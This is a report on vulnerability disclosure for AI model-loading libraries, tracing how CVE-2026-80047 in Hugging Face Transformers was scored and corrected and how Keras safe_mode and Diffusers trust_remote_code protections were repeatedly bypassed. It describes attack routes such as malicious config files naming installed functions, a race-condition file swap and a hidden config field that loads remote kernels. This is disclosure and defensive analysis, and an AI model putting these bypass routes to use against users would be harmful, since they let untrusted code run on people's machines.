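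## Hugging Face Transformers: how one CVE record was issued, scored and corrected

On 1 September 2026 CERT/CC published another vulnerability note before a fix was available, for Transformers, Hugging Face's Python library for loading and running AI models. Unlike SGLang's maintainers, Hugging Face responded. It released a fix eight days later, corrected the list of affected versions, and objected to the severity score and to one of the harms CERT/CC described. The dispute shows who writes each part of a CVE record and who can change it.

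The flaw involves the `trust_remote_code` setting. A model's author can add a Python file, `generate.py`, that changes how the model produces its output, and Transformers should prompt the user for approval before accepting it. The affected versions downloaded the file and saved it in a cache folder on the user's disk before prompting. If the user refused, the file stayed on the disk, but the library did not run it. This makes the flaw milder than the one described in OSV's *CVE-2026-4372*, which bypassed the setting altogether.

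### What counts as a vulnerability

All CNAs follow the same rulebook, the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026). The current version took effect on 25 August 2026, the same day CERT/CC reserved an ID for the Transformers flaw. The program had 480 CNAs in late 2025 and had published 46,959 records in a year, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Technical Workshop Meeting Notes 2025* (2025). Most of the rulebook's tests for what counts as a vulnerability are recommendations, so two CNAs can disagree about the same behaviour without either breaking a rule.

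The program defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition also covers conditions that let someone violate a security policy, even an unwritten one. The Transformers flaw fits most easily as a policy violation. A consent prompt implies that a stranger's code stays off the machine without the user's consent, but the library saved the code before the user agreed.

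A CNA should accept a maintainer's judgement that a vulnerability exists. Hugging Face listed Transformers as affected and called the order of the steps a defect, so neither side disputed that the flaw should get an ID. If a CNA can't decide whether a vulnerability exists after an honest effort, it should assign an ID so that people can refer to the problem while they debate it. A CNA also may not base its decision solely on the type of technology, and the rules give AI as an example.

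Default settings are harder to classify. CNAs should treat an insecure default as a vulnerability, especially if it allows a direct attack or would surprise users. They may make an exception for a default that is widely known and consistently documented. If an administrator knowingly loosens a well-documented setting, CNAs should not count the result as a vulnerability. The August revision added guidance on this point. SGLang's scheduler port would still be a hard case, because it is private by default but open in the installation guide's examples. The disputed CVE in Ray, a system for running AI workloads on many machines, involves much the same question.

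When a fix leaves part of the problem open, the CNA may also choose whether to assign a new ID or keep using the old one. A new ID makes scanners flag machines whose owners thought they had finished patching, while keeping the old one means changing a record that many people have already read and acted on. CERT/CC chose a new ID when Dayal bypassed SGLang's pickle filter. The current rules discourage assigning IDs for merely bypassing a protection widely known to be imperfect, unless the protection is fundamentally ineffective, as a denylist in front of pickle arguably is.

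### How many IDs a flaw gets

CNAs count flaws by asking whether a developer could fix each one independently. Orca's two network flaws in SGLang were in separate modules, so they needed two IDs. Two mistakes that cause harm only in combination share one ID. If the CNA can't tell whether the flaws are independent, it should also assign one.

Products that contain the same vulnerable code can share a CVE ID. A company that bundles an affected copy of Transformers in its own product should therefore refer to CVE-2026-80047 rather than request another ID. Updating the bundled copy does not count as a new vulnerability.

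If a feature can be used safely, each product that uses it unsafely must get its own CVE ID. Pickle is safe enough for data that a program wrote itself, so the many AI tools that unpickle messages from untrusted sources get separate CVEs instead of sharing one assigned to Python. As a result, AI software has many more CVEs than distinct kinds of flaw, but each project gets a record of its own affected versions, which operators need.

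### Who assigns the ID

The CNA whose scope best fits the flaw, often the company that makes the product, has the right of first refusal. If the flaw is already public and that CNA refuses or does not respond within 72 hours, the decision passes to a Root, an organisation that supervises a group of CNAs. If the Root agrees that the flaw is real, it must get another CNA to assign an ID within a further 72 hours.

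If a flaw is still private, the next step depends on why the CNA refused to assign an ID. If the CNA denies that a vulnerability exists, the requester has to start a dispute. If it agrees that one exists but doesn't want to assign an ID, the finder can assign one if they are also a CNA with a suitable scope, or ask a CNA of last resort.

A CNA of last resort takes cases that no other CNA will. MITRE, the non-profit that is also the CVE Program's secretariat, is one, and Red Hat does the same job for the CNAs it supervises (Red Hat, 2025). Because these bodies receive so many requests, the rules do not require them to publish an advisory or to notify a maintainer who is not a CNA. The maintainers of a small AI project can therefore first learn of a CVE in their own software when a user asks about it.

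A maintainer cannot stop any of this by refusing to take part. According to a comment in the CVE Program's *CVE CNA Workshop Meeting Notes 2024* (2024), the program has no mechanism for blocking an assignment, and if a CNA declines to write a record, someone else will write it. The CNA can then dispute that record.

Hugging Face does not appear to be a CNA for Transformers. If it were, other CNAs would have to offer it the first chance to assign IDs for flaws in the library, and it would probably have assigned some of them. CERT/CC assigned CVE-2026-80047, and huntr, a bug-bounty platform, assigned CVE-2026-4372. Huntr also assigned CVE-2026-9856, for a flaw that lets a malicious model write files outside the intended folder when a user saves part of it, according to Lutra Security's *Path Traversal in huggingface/transformers* (2026). This evidence is indirect, because a CNA can decline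 and let another CNA assign the ID, but either way Hugging Face did not write this record.

### From a GitHub report to a CVE ID

Many finders never deal with a Root or a CNA of last resort, because they report through GitHub's private form. The draft advisory comes with a GHSA number, but getting a CVE ID takes a separate request.

GitHub is a CNA and can assign CVE IDs to flaws in projects that no other CNA covers. GitHub's *Repository security advisories* describes the steps. Someone with admin permission on the draft advisory fills in the affected versions and requests an ID. GitHub usually reviews the request within 72 hours and, if the flaw qualifies, reserves an ID while the advisory is private. When the maintainer publishes the advisory, GitHub publishes the CVE record.

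GitHub's reviewers also edit the CVE requests they receive. *Why you shouldn’t fear requesting a CVE for your open source project* (GitHub, 2022) describes this as an "editorial service" that checks each request against the CVE rules. It is probably the easiest way for a volunteer who has never written an advisory to produce a usable record.

The finder depends on the maintainer at the start and end of this process. According to GitHub's *Publishing a repository security advisory*, only owners, security managers and users with the admin role can publish an advisory or request a CVE ID for it. If nobody opens the report, the finder has a GHSA number that the public cannot see, and has no way to get a CVE ID from it. This happened with SGLang, where the CVE IDs came from CERT/CC's own cases instead. Finders in this position can go to a coordinator, a bounty platform that is also a CNA, or a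 CNA of last resort, and each route has its own delays. huntr's *huggingface / transformers* page lists nine days for a first response and nine for a review, but gives no time for a fix.

After publication, GitHub reviews the advisory again before adding it to the GitHub Advisory Database. This second review can take another 72 hours. Dependabot uses the database to warn developers when their projects depend on a vulnerable package. GitHub urges maintainers to name a fixed version before publishing, because otherwise Dependabot will warn developers without offering a safe version to install.

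### Publication after four weeks

Prasanna Dabi found the Transformers flaw, and CERT/CC notified Hugging Face of it on 4 August 2026. On 25 August CERT/CC reserved the CVE ID, a step that holds the number without publishing any details. On 1 September, 28 days after contacting the company, CERT/CC published the CVE record and its note, *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk prior to consent* (2026). The note listed Hugging Face's status as "Unknown" and contained no statement from the company.

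CERT/CC published its note 28 days after contacting Hugging Face on 4 August, well short of its usual 45. Counted from that date, the 45 days would have ended on 18 September, nine days after Hugging Face released the fix. But the period may have started with Dabi's initial report, and the note gives no date for that. If Dabi reported the flaw around 18 July, CERT/CC published on schedule, and about 17 of the 45 days had passed before it contacted the company.

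The early date probably did little direct harm, because an attacker gains little from a file the library will not run. But it meant that CERT/CC published without the maintainer's corrections. The CVE rules allow this, since CNAs should assign IDs whether or not a fix exists, but a CVE record must name at least one affected product. The version range CERT/CC gave was wrong at both ends.

### The wrong versions

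The first note listed versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 as affected. The revised note of 24 September lists 4.57.0 to 5.16.1 and gives 5.17.0 as the fixed version. In a statement that CERT/CC published with the revision, Hugging Face says the faulty function, `load_custom_generate()`, did not exist before version 4.52. The company says the function originally prompted for consent first, until version 4.57.0 reversed the order of the steps.

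| Transformers version | What the library did | Note of 1 September | Note of 24 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.49.0 until 4.52 | Did not have the function | Affected | Not affected |
| 4.52 to 4.56.2 | Asked before downloading the file | Affected | Not affected |
| 4.57.0 to 4.57.6 | Saved the file during an ordinary model load | Affected | Affected |
| 5.0.0 to 5.8.1 | Saved the file if the user asked for custom generation | Affected | Affected |
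| After 5.8.1, up to 5.16.1 | Saved the file if the user asked for custom generation | Not listed | Affected |
| 5.17.0 | Asks before saving the file | Not yet released | Fixed |

The error at the top of the range was more dangerous because people who had kept Transformers up to date were running a version above 5.8.1, which a scanner relying on the record would have reported as unaffected. The 5.8.1 limit was probably the newest version that Dabi had tested, but the CVE record presented it as the last affected version. A finder's last tested version is useful information, but it doesn't show that later versions are unaffected. Huntr's record for CVE-2026-9856, reserved on 28 May, stops at a development version of 5.8.0, so 5.8.1 most likely came out in late spring or early summer.

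The contradiction was visible on the first day. CERT/CC wrote that no patch was available, but the affected version range implied that every version after 5.8.1 was free of the flaw. If nobody had fixed the code, it would have been safer to set no upper limit or to mark later versions as "unknown", which the CVE rules permit.

The mistake at the lower end of the listed range produced false alarms. A machine running 4.56.2 did not have the flaw but would have appeared on a list of vulnerable machines. If its owner upgraded in the first week of September to get out of the listed range, any available version above 5.8.1 would have introduced the flaw.

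CERT/CC's advice had another flaw for users of 4.57. CERT/CC told people to avoid calling `load_custom_generate()` on models they did not trust. But versions 4.57.0 to 4.57.6 automatically called that function whenever someone used the ordinary `from_pretrained()` command to load a model that contained the file, so users who followed the advice could still receive the file.

The revised note corrects the version range but still implies that loading a malicious model always triggers the flaw. That is true only for 4.57. From 5.0.0 on, the user has to request custom generation explicitly. Only Hugging Face's statement makes this distinction, and it is the only part of the current note that offers help to people who can't upgrade. Hugging Face advises them to check a model's files before loading it on 4.57, delete the cached modules, and work offline if they have already downloaded the weights.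 It names no fixed 4.x release, so a team that isn't ready for version 5 has to rely on these mitigations or go back to 4.56.2 and lose any other improvements in 4.57.

### Two scores from one formula

The record first appeared without a severity score, judging by the copy in Lutra Security's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk prior to consent* (2026). By 3 September, CISA, which adds data to other organisations' CVE records, had rated the flaw 7.8, or "High". Hugging Face rates it 4.3.

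Both use CVSS 3.1, which turns eight choices about a flaw into a number. Four of the choices describe how difficult the attack is, and three describe the damage to confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A). The eighth, scope, covers whether the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component. CISA and Hugging Face both answered that it does not, which leaves the simpler version of the formula:

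Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

Base score = Impact + Exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10

Each choice stands for a fixed number from the CVSS specification.

| Metric | CISA | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | Local, 0.55 | Network, 0.85 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Low, 0.77 | Low, 0.77 |
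| Privileges required (PR) | Low, 0.62 | None, 0.85 |
| User interaction (UI) | None, 0.85 | Required, 0.62 |
| Confidentiality (C) | High, 0.56 | None, 0 |
| Integrity (I) | High, 0.56 | Low, 0.22 |
| Availability (A) | High, 0.56 | None, 0 |
| Impact | 5.873 | 1.412 |
| Exploitability | 1.835 | 2.835 |
| Base score | 7.8 | 4.3 |

For CISA's score, the damage term is 1 − 0.44 × 0.44 × 0.44, or 0.915, and multiplying it by 6.42 gives an impact of 5.873. Exploitability is 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85, or 1.835. The sum is 7.708, which rounds up to 7.8. Because CVSS rounds up only at the end, the published subscores may not add up to the published total. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-80047* (2026), from Croatia's national response team, lists 5.9 and 1.8, which add up to 7.7, next to a total of 7.8.

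In Hugging Face's score, only integrity is affected, so the damage term is 0.22 and the impact is 1.412. Exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62, or 2.835. Impact and exploitability add up to 4.248, which rounds up to 4.3.

Hugging Face rated the attack as easier to carry out than CISA did. With Hugging Face's exploitability ratings and CISA's impact ratings, the flaw would score 8.8. The three impact ratings therefore account for more than the entire difference between the two published scores.

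Hugging Face's choices match CERT/CC's description of the attack better than CISA's do. The attacker publishes a model on the internet, needs no account on the victim's computer, and has to wait for the victim to load the model. CISA's choices describe an attacker who already has an account on the machine and needs no help from anyone else.

Three "High" ratings for damage mean that the attacker can read, change and disrupt almost everything the vulnerable software can reach. Hugging Face replies that this describes running code, which the library prevented, according to CERT/CC's own text. Mend.io's *CVE-2026-80047* (2026), an entry in a security company's database, supports the lower figure. Mend.io had reached 4.3, with all the same choices, by 2 September, three weeks before CERT/CC published Hugging Face's statement. The entry repeats the text of the CVE record, so it adds no new evidence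 about the flaw, but it suggests that the text alone was enough to arrive at a modest score.

But Hugging Face also made a mistake by labeling 4.3 "Low". On the CVSS scale, "Low" covers 0.1 to 3.9 and "Medium" covers 4.0 to 6.9. The label would have been correct for 3.3, the score produced by combining Hugging Face's assessment of the damage with CISA's assessment of the attack. The error could lead a company that postpones updates labeled "Low" to delay this one.

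### Could the saved code run later?

CISA has not explained its score, but a risk described in CERT/CC's note could justify a high one. CERT/CC says that where cache paths are reused, Transformers might later run the attacker's saved file while loading a model the user trusts. If so, a user who refuses consent could still be attacked later.

Hugging Face rejects this. When Transformers saves code from the Hub, Hugging Face's site for sharing models, it puts the file in a folder whose path includes a 40-character commit hash. Git, the Hub's version-control system, calculates this hash from the repository's contents and history, so changing any file changes the hash. Python also loads the code under a name that includes the hash. Hugging Face says that two models, or two revisions of the same model, therefore cannot share a path, and that it would welcome a proof of concept.

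The argument is strong for the case it covers. To plant a file where a trusted model's code is loaded from, an attacker would need a repository with different contents and the same hash as the trusted one. An exact copy of the trusted repository would have the same hash, but it would contain the same harmless code. If a user refuses a model's code and later accepts the same revision, the saved file could run, but by then the user has agreed to that exact code.

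But Hugging Face limits its claim to repositories on the Hub. Transformers can also load models from a folder on the user's own disk, and its statement doesn't cover how the library names the cached code in that case. Another program might import files directly from the cache folder without going through the consent check. Neither route resembles the attack CERT/CC describes, in which the victim loads a published model, but "cache paths are reused" is vague enough to include both.

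A test could settle most of this. A tester would load an untrusted model in an affected version, refuse consent, and then load a different, trusted model on the same machine. If the first model's code ran during the second load, CERT/CC would be right. If it didn't run, that would prove less, but the tester could repeat the test with models from the Hub and from local folders, in the first and last affected versions, and check in the source code that no two paths can coincide. Hugging Face accepts that the file is saved, and Dabi's report may have included a proof of concept for that step, but nobody has published one for running the file later.

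Whether cached code can run would largely decide the score. If it can, all three damage ratings go back to "High". The attack would also depend on the victim's later behaviour, so a scorer would probably raise the attack complexity. With Hugging Face's other choices unchanged, the score would then be 7.5, close to CISA's figure. If cached code can't run, 4.3 is about right. Until someone produces evidence, Hugging Face has the better case, because it has described a specific mechanism that prevents the harm, while CERT/CC has described only a possibility. CERT/CC nevertheless kept the claim in its revised note, where it appears near the top and the rebuttal appears further down.

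### Who can change the record

Anyone can dispute a decision that a vulnerability exists, the assignment of a CVE ID, or the contents of a CVE record. The parties should try to settle the dispute themselves before starting the CVE Program's formal procedure. If the dispute ends with a "disputed" tag, the record must include an explanation, and program members must display both the tag and the explanation. The ID remains valid, so a company's scanner may continue to report the flaw.

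A CNA can also withdraw a published record by rejecting it, usually because no vulnerability exists after all or because two IDs cover the same flaw. When merging duplicates, the CNA should consider which ID came first and which one people already use. CERT/CC and VulnCheck would merge the two records for SGLang's debugging tool this way if they turn out to describe one flaw.

Disagreement about severity is not enough for either outcome. In its 2022 guidance, GitHub advises maintainers who disagree with a score to ask the CNA that assigned the ID for a different one. That would not have helped Hugging Face much, because the CNA was CERT/CC and the score came from CISA.

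CISA can add a score because a CVE record has separate sections for separate authors. The CNA writes the description and the affected versions. An Authorized Data Publisher (ADP) such as CISA adds its own section and cannot rewrite the CNA's. The CVE Program's *CVE-2025-14926* (2025), a record for another flaw in Transformers, shows how this usually works. The CNA had supplied a score of 7.8, and CISA added only its assessment that there was no known exploitation, that attackers could not automate the attack, and that a successful attack would give them total control. For CVE-2026-80047, CERT/CC had not supplied a score, and CISA added one.

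CERT/CC could therefore correct the version range but not CISA's score. It could have added a second score in its own section but apparently did not, since OSV's *CVE-2026-80047* (2026), which is built directly from the CVE record, still listed only the 7.8 score on 28 October. Hugging Face put its objection in the vendor statement, which CERT/CC printed in full. This was the quickest way to publish the objection, but software that compares version numbers and scores does not read vendor statements.

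### Where the correction arrived

By 28 October OSV had the correct range of affected versions, and its entry listed 21 downstream advisories, which software distributors write for their own packages. The corrected range had a good chance of reaching those distributors automatically, and the disputed score was distributed the same way.

According to Hugging Face's statement of 24 September, CISA's score of 7.8 also appeared in GitHub's advisory for the flaw and in NVD, which now analyses fewer records itself. GitHub's copy may be easier to change, since anyone can propose an edit to its Advisory Database. Whoever proposes one will need to explain why GitHub should prefer a maintainer's score to a government agency's, and could start with the reasoning about commit hashes.

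In early September, *CVE-2026-80047*, the entry in the Linux distribution Debian's security tracker, had the old range, and its only analysis was the word "check". This is a note to Debian's volunteers that somebody still has to find out whether the distribution ships the affected code.

Copies that people had written by hand became more outdated. INTERNET Watch's *「Hugging Face Transformers」に脆弱性、ユーザーの同意前にPythonファイルを保存* (2026), a Japanese news report from 2 September, gave the original range of affected versions and said there was no patch. Both statements matched CERT/CC's note at the time, but someone reading the article today would wrongly conclude that version 5.10 is safe and that no fix exists.

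Finland's national cyber security centre had the same problem with an official notice. *CVE-2026-80047*, a page on the Czech site viry.cz that collects security warnings, still showed the Finnish entry in November, with the old range, the classification "Critical" and the words "Solution: Unavailable", although the fix had been out for almost two months. The same page listed a score of 0.00 from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), a statistical forecast of which flaws attackers will use. That score put the chance of exploitation in the following month at close to zero. Together, Hugging Face, the CVSS scale, CISA and the Finnish notice gave one unwanted file in a cache folder every severity label from "Low" to "Critical".

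## Keras and Diffusers: safe-loading settings that were bypassed

The Transformers flaw that CERT/CC and Hugging Face argued about left an unwanted file on the user's disk. Other flaws in model-loading libraries let a stranger's code run even though the user had left the protective setting on. That setting is `safe_mode` in Keras, a library for building neural networks, and `trust_remote_code` in Hugging Face's libraries. Between March 2025 and July 2026, bypasses of these settings led to a dozen CVE records. The maintainers usually fixed the bypass that had been reported, and the next finder used a closely related one.

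### Lambda layers and CERT/CC's 2024 note

Keras builds a neural network from layers, each of which does one step of the calculation. Most layers come with the library, but for an unusual step a developer can wrap a short Python function in a Lambda layer. Keras can then save the function's code in the model file, and the code runs on the computer of anyone who loads the model. An attacker could add such a layer to a copy of a popular model and share the copy.

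CERT/CC told Google, which it lists as the vendor for Keras, about this risk on 10 January 2024. CERT/CC published its note VU#253266, *Keras 2 Lambda Layers Allow Arbitrary Code Injection in TensorFlow Models* (CERT/CC, 2024), 97 days later, on 16 April, with the vulnerability ID CVE-2024-3660.

Google did not consider this a vulnerability. It pointed to the security documentation of TensorFlow, the machine-learning library underneath Keras, which warns that using an untrusted model is equivalent to running untrusted code. CERT/CC recorded Google as "Not Affected" but assigned a CVE ID to give users a reason to move to Keras 2.13 or later. CERT/CC also doubted that the many newcomers who download models from public sites had understood the warning. They may assume that a model loaded through a trusted library runs only that library's code. CERT/CC asked the developers of such libraries to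 make this true as far as they can.

Keras 2.13 and later have `safe_mode`, which is on by default and makes Keras refuse Lambda layers that contain stored Python code. The check covered only the newest file format, `.keras`, and not the older SavedModel and H5 formats. CERT/CC explained this limit in the note's description, but in the solution section it only told users to upgrade and keep `safe_mode` on. Its advice to use the new format comes further down, so a user who stopped reading after the solution could upgrade and then load an H5 file without this protection.

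### Six bypasses in thirteen months

A `.keras` file is an archive that holds the model's weights and a configuration file, `config.json`, which lists the model's parts by name. Keras looks up each name and builds the part. Safe mode stopped the file from bringing its own Python code, but an attacker could still use the configuration to name almost any function already installed on the user's computer and supply its arguments.

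Google, the CNA for Keras, published this flaw as CVE-2025-1550 on 11 March 2025, according to GCVE's *Arbitrary Code Execution via Crafted Keras Config for Model Loading* (2025), an entry in a European vulnerability database. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-10719* (2025) credits Gabriele Digregorio and one other person. Mevlüt Akçam, who looks for flaws in model files through huntr, had also found it before Google filed the CVE, according to huntr's introduction to Akçam's *Inside CVE-2025-1550*.

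Keras 3.9, released on 4 March 2025, limited the lookup to functions from Keras itself and three companion packages. Eight days later, the software security company JFrog showed that the fix was incomplete. JFrog's *Is TensorFlow Keras “Safe Mode” Actually Safe?* (2025) explains that the approved packages include a function that downloads a file from a web address and saves it in any folder the caller chooses. A malicious configuration could use that function to overwrite files on the user's computer, which is often enough to take over the machine. Peng Zhou reported the same problem independently.

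According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-8747* (2025), Google published the CVE for this bypass on 11 August and told users to upgrade to Keras 3.11.0. For the 152 days between JFrog's post and that record, anyone could read how to attack Keras 3.9, while the official advice for CVE-2025-1550 was that 3.9 fixed the problem.

Some databases were wrong about the first fix as well. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-1550* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists only versions below 3.8.0 as affected. Keras's own advisory gives 3.9 as the fixed version, and JFrog found that before 3.9 an attacker could name functions from any module. A scanner using INCIBE's product data would have reported 3.8.0 as safe.

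Digregorio then found that a configuration could also call the Keras function that turns safe mode off. A malicious file could call it first and then load a Lambda layer, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-9906* (2025). GitLab explains in its database entry that Keras 3.11.0 applies safe mode before reading anything from the file, and the configuration can no longer change the setting.

The H5 gap that CERT/CC had described in April 2024 was still open. If a user loaded an `.h5` file with `safe_mode=True`, Keras ignored the setting without a warning. Digregorio reported this to Google's bug-bounty team, which recommended contacting the Keras developers. An e-mail to the address in Keras's security policy got no reply, so Digregorio filed a private GitHub report.

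In that report, published in OSV's *The Keras Model.load_model method silently ignores safe_mode=True* (2025), Digregorio admits that the behaviour matched the documentation, which limits the setting to the newest format. But when Digregorio asked several colleagues, all security researchers, what they would expect to happen, none expected Keras to ignore the setting, even after reading the documentation. The sample is tiny, but these people know far more about the subject than most Keras users. Google assigned CVE-2025-9905, 17 months after calling the wider problem a matter of documentation.

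The release that closed two bypasses also contained a new one. Keras can wrap a component written in PyTorch as a layer, and in versions 3.11.0 to 3.11.2 that wrapper loaded the component with PyTorch's unrestricted, pickle-based loader, even in safe mode. Esteban Tonglet and Kasimir Schulz of HiddenLayer, an AI security company, reported the flaw on 30 July 2025, and the developers published a fix two weeks later. The two sides then failed to arrange a joint announcement. According to the timeline in HiddenLayer's *Unsafe deserialization function leads to code execution when loading a Keras model* (2025), the developers agreed to a CVE ID on 25 August but had not replied about coordinated disclosure by 25 September. HiddenLayer published on 17 October, 65 days after the fix.

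The weak point in January 2026 was TFSMLayer, a layer that loads a second model in the older SavedModel format. Keras loaded that second model without applying safe mode, so an attacker's code could run when the user ran the model. *pypi Keras 3.13.2*, a copy of the release notes from about 30 January, describes the flaw. Huntr published the CVE record on 13 April, more than ten weeks later, according to Lutra Security's *Safe Mode Bypass in keras-team/keras* (2026).

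The last column of the table counts the days from the previous fix to the publication of the new CVE or advisory, except in the first row, where the count starts from CERT/CC's 2024 note. Version 3.11.0 was available no later than 11 August 2025, so the gaps counted from that version are minimums.

| CVE ID | Finder | Path left open | Fix | Fixed version | Days since the previous fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
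| CVE-2025-1550 | Gabriele Digregorio and one other; also Mevlüt Akçam | Configuration could name functions from any Python module | Lookup limited to four Keras packages | 3.9 | 329 |
| CVE-2025-8747 | Andrey Polkovnichenko of JFrog; also Peng Zhou | Keras's own download function | Pull request 21429 | 3.11.0 | 160 (8 to the first public account) |
| CVE-2025-9906 | Gabriele Digregorio | Configuration could turn safe mode off | Pull request 21429 | 3.11.0 | 199 |
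| CVE-2025-9905 | Gabriele Digregorio | Setting had no effect on H5 files | Pull request 21602 | 3.11.3 | At least 39 |
| CVE-2025-49655 | Esteban Tonglet and Kasimir Schulz of HiddenLayer | PyTorch wrapper used unrestricted loading | Code change of 13 August 2025 | 3.11.3 | At least 67 |
| CVE-2026-1462 | A report through huntr | TFSMLayer loaded a second model unchecked | Layer refused in safe mode | 3.13.2 and 3.12.1 | 243 (from the August 2025 change) |

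The table leaves out CVE-2025-12058 and CVE-2025-12060, which also involved malicious files loaded in safe mode.

Two more CVEs followed in July 2026, both affecting programs that build layers directly from a configuration instead of using the normal loading command. The normal command turns safe mode on while it runs, but outside it the setting has no value. In CVE-2026-12481, the Lambda check treated "not set" as "off", according to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-12481 keras* (2026). CVE-2026-12484 is in the PyTorch wrapper that HiddenLayer had reported a year earlier. Lutra Security's *Unsafe Deserialization in keras.layers.TorchModuleWrapper.from_config* (2026) lists version 3.15.0 as vulnerable. The 2025 fix had protected people who loaded whole models, but developers who called the wrapper directly still got unrestricted loading by default.

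In May 2026, the Keras developers again had to address older formats separately. They tightened their checks on H5 data and extended them to legacy `.h5` files, according to the release notes in *pypi keras 3.14.1*.

### Denylists, allowlists and data-only formats

At first, safe mode blocked stored Python code and allowed everything else in a model file. But a configuration that can name functions also gives an attacker access to everything in Python's standard library and in every package on the computer.

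As with SGLang's pickle filter, no denylist could cover all the dangerous functions in that collection, and some functions are dangerous only in combination. JFrog bypassed the original safe mode with an ordinary sorting function from the standard library, which calls a function passed to it as an argument. A maintainer writing a denylist would have had little reason to include the sorting function.

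Keras 3.9 switched to an allowlist, but the list approved whole packages instead of individual functions. The four approved packages contain many functions written for trusted callers, such as the download function and the switch for safe mode. Polkovnichenko's report, in OSV's *Keras vulnerable to CVE-2025-1550 bypass via reuse of internal functionality* (2025), suggested that Keras could audit the four packages and block dangerous functions, let users reject every Lambda layer, or let users list the functions that a Lambda layer may call.

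A short list of approved functions would be safer, but it would reject some legitimate models until someone adds the functions they need. Even that list would not have stopped the attacks through TFSMLayer or the PyTorch wrapper, because both are genuine Keras layers and would probably have been on it. The maintainers also have to check that each approved layer is safe when an attacker chooses its arguments, and check again when the layer changes.

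A data-only format such as safetensors avoids much of this, because the file contains no function names to look up. But a program also needs a description of how the model's layers fit together. Keras keeps that description in `config.json`, a plain text file that contains no code. The loader was dangerous because it took names from that text and called the functions they referred to.

Switching to a data-only format helps only if the loader also treats the contents as data. The model's structure then has to come from code the user already has. This is easy for common designs, but for an unusual one the user must install the author's code separately. That is less convenient, but it makes it clear to users that they are choosing to trust the code. In 2024, CERT/CC recommended that model authors prefer formats that cannot carry arbitrary code, and that sites hosting models scan for files that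 do.

### Diffusers: checked in one function, loaded in another

Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio, gets about 7 million downloads a month. Like Transformers, it is supposed to run a model's own code only if the user has set `trust_remote_code`. Researchers at the security company Zafran found two ways around the setting, and the GitHub user Vancir reported three more. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) traces all five to the same design.

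Diffusers loads a model in two stages. The first function downloads the files, reads the configuration and decides whether the model contains custom code. If it does and the user has not consented, loading stops. Otherwise, a second function reads the downloaded copy, works out again which code to use, and runs it without another check. Any custom code that the first function misses but the second finds therefore runs without the user's consent.

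CVE-2026-44827 comes from a slip of this kind. When the user does not name a custom code file, Python stores the special value `None` instead. The checking function handled `None` correctly and concluded that there was no custom code, but the loading function put the value into a file name and looked for `None.py`. If the model contained that file, Diffusers ran it. The attack worked with the simplest loading command and nothing unusual in the configuration, and the model could still produce normal images afterwards.

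The second Zafran finding, CVE-2026-45804, depends on timing. Diffusers fetched the configuration in one request and the remaining files in another, and each request asked for the newest version of the model. An attacker could publish a harmless configuration, replace it between the two requests, and then change it back. The gap lasted about 0.3 seconds in Zaban and Shani's local tests. An attacker could not reliably hit a chosen victim, but the owner of a popular model could repeat the swap and catch a small share of the people downloading it. The attack requires a fresh download, because Diffusers skips the second request if the files are already on disk.

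CVE-2026-44513 covers Vancir's three variants. In one, the user loaded a model from one repository and custom code from another, and Diffusers searched for the code in the wrong repository's file list. In the other two, the user loaded a model from a local folder, so Diffusers had nothing to download and never called the function that contained the check.

Hugging Face fixed all of these bypasses in version 0.38.0 by moving the check into the function that all custom code must pass through, whether from the Hub or a local folder. This is better than patching each variant because it does not depend on knowing the attacker's route. The pull request was meant to fix the problem Vancir reported, but it also closed the `None.py` route, according to GCVE's *Diffusers has a trust_remote_code bypass via custom_pipeline and local custom components* (2026).

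That may explain why Hugging Face released the fix on 30 April 2026 but didn't acknowledge Zafran's 19 March report or start the CVE process until the first week of May. Hugging Face may have fixed the flaws Zafran reported before anyone there had studied them.

The new check cannot protect users who have already consented. Zaban and Shani found a related flaw in Transformers: some loading routes record the model revision a user requests but do not pass it to the function that fetches the code. A trusted model's author could briefly swap in malicious code, and Transformers would print a warning and run it. Hugging Face's security team has acknowledged the problem. Users can protect themselves by specifying exact revisions for both the model and its code.

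### CVE-2026-4372: a configuration field that avoided the check

Another flaw in Transformers let an attacker run code with `trust_remote_code` off, this time with only one line in a configuration file. Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise* describes how three ordinary design decisions combined to cause the flaw.

When Transformers reads a model's `config.json`, it copies every field into an internal settings object, including those meant only for the library's own use. One of these private fields selects the code for attention, the calculation by which a language model relates words to one another. Since March 2025, Transformers has also been able to download optimised attention code, called kernels, from the Hub. If the private field contained what looked like a Hub repository name, Transformers downloaded the package and imported it, which ran code inside the package.

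The developers had seen part of the danger. Transformers ignored the public version of the field in a model's configuration and removed the private version when saving a model, but it did not remove the private version when reading someone else's file.

Transformers 5.3.0 fixes the flaw in two ways. It skips two named private fields when it copies the configuration, but this denylist will miss any dangerous field that isn't on it. It also requires `trust_remote_code` before it loads a kernel from outside Hugging Face's own kernel collection. The second check is stronger because, as in Diffusers, it runs where the code is loaded, so it should still work if an attacker finds another way to supply the kernel's name.

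| Step | Diffusers (Zaban and Shani) | Transformers (Pluto Security) |
|---|---|---|
| First report | 19 March 2026 | 23 February 2026, to huntr |
| Setback | No acknowledgement until May | Huntr's bot closed the report as a duplicate |
| Code change | Pull request 13448 | Opened 2 March, merged 3 March |
| Release with the fix | 30 April | 4 March |
| CVE record published | 14 May (`None.py`) and 20 May (timing) | 24 May |
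| Days from report to fix | 42 | 9 |
| Days from fix to CVE record | 14 and 20 | 81 |

Huntr's automated triage closed Pluto's report after matching it to an unrelated one from 2024, and lowered the finder's reputation score. Pluto then filed a private GitHub report and later e-mailed Hugging Face, which fixed the flaw within days and asked huntr to reopen the case. A finder less sure of the result might not have tried a second channel.

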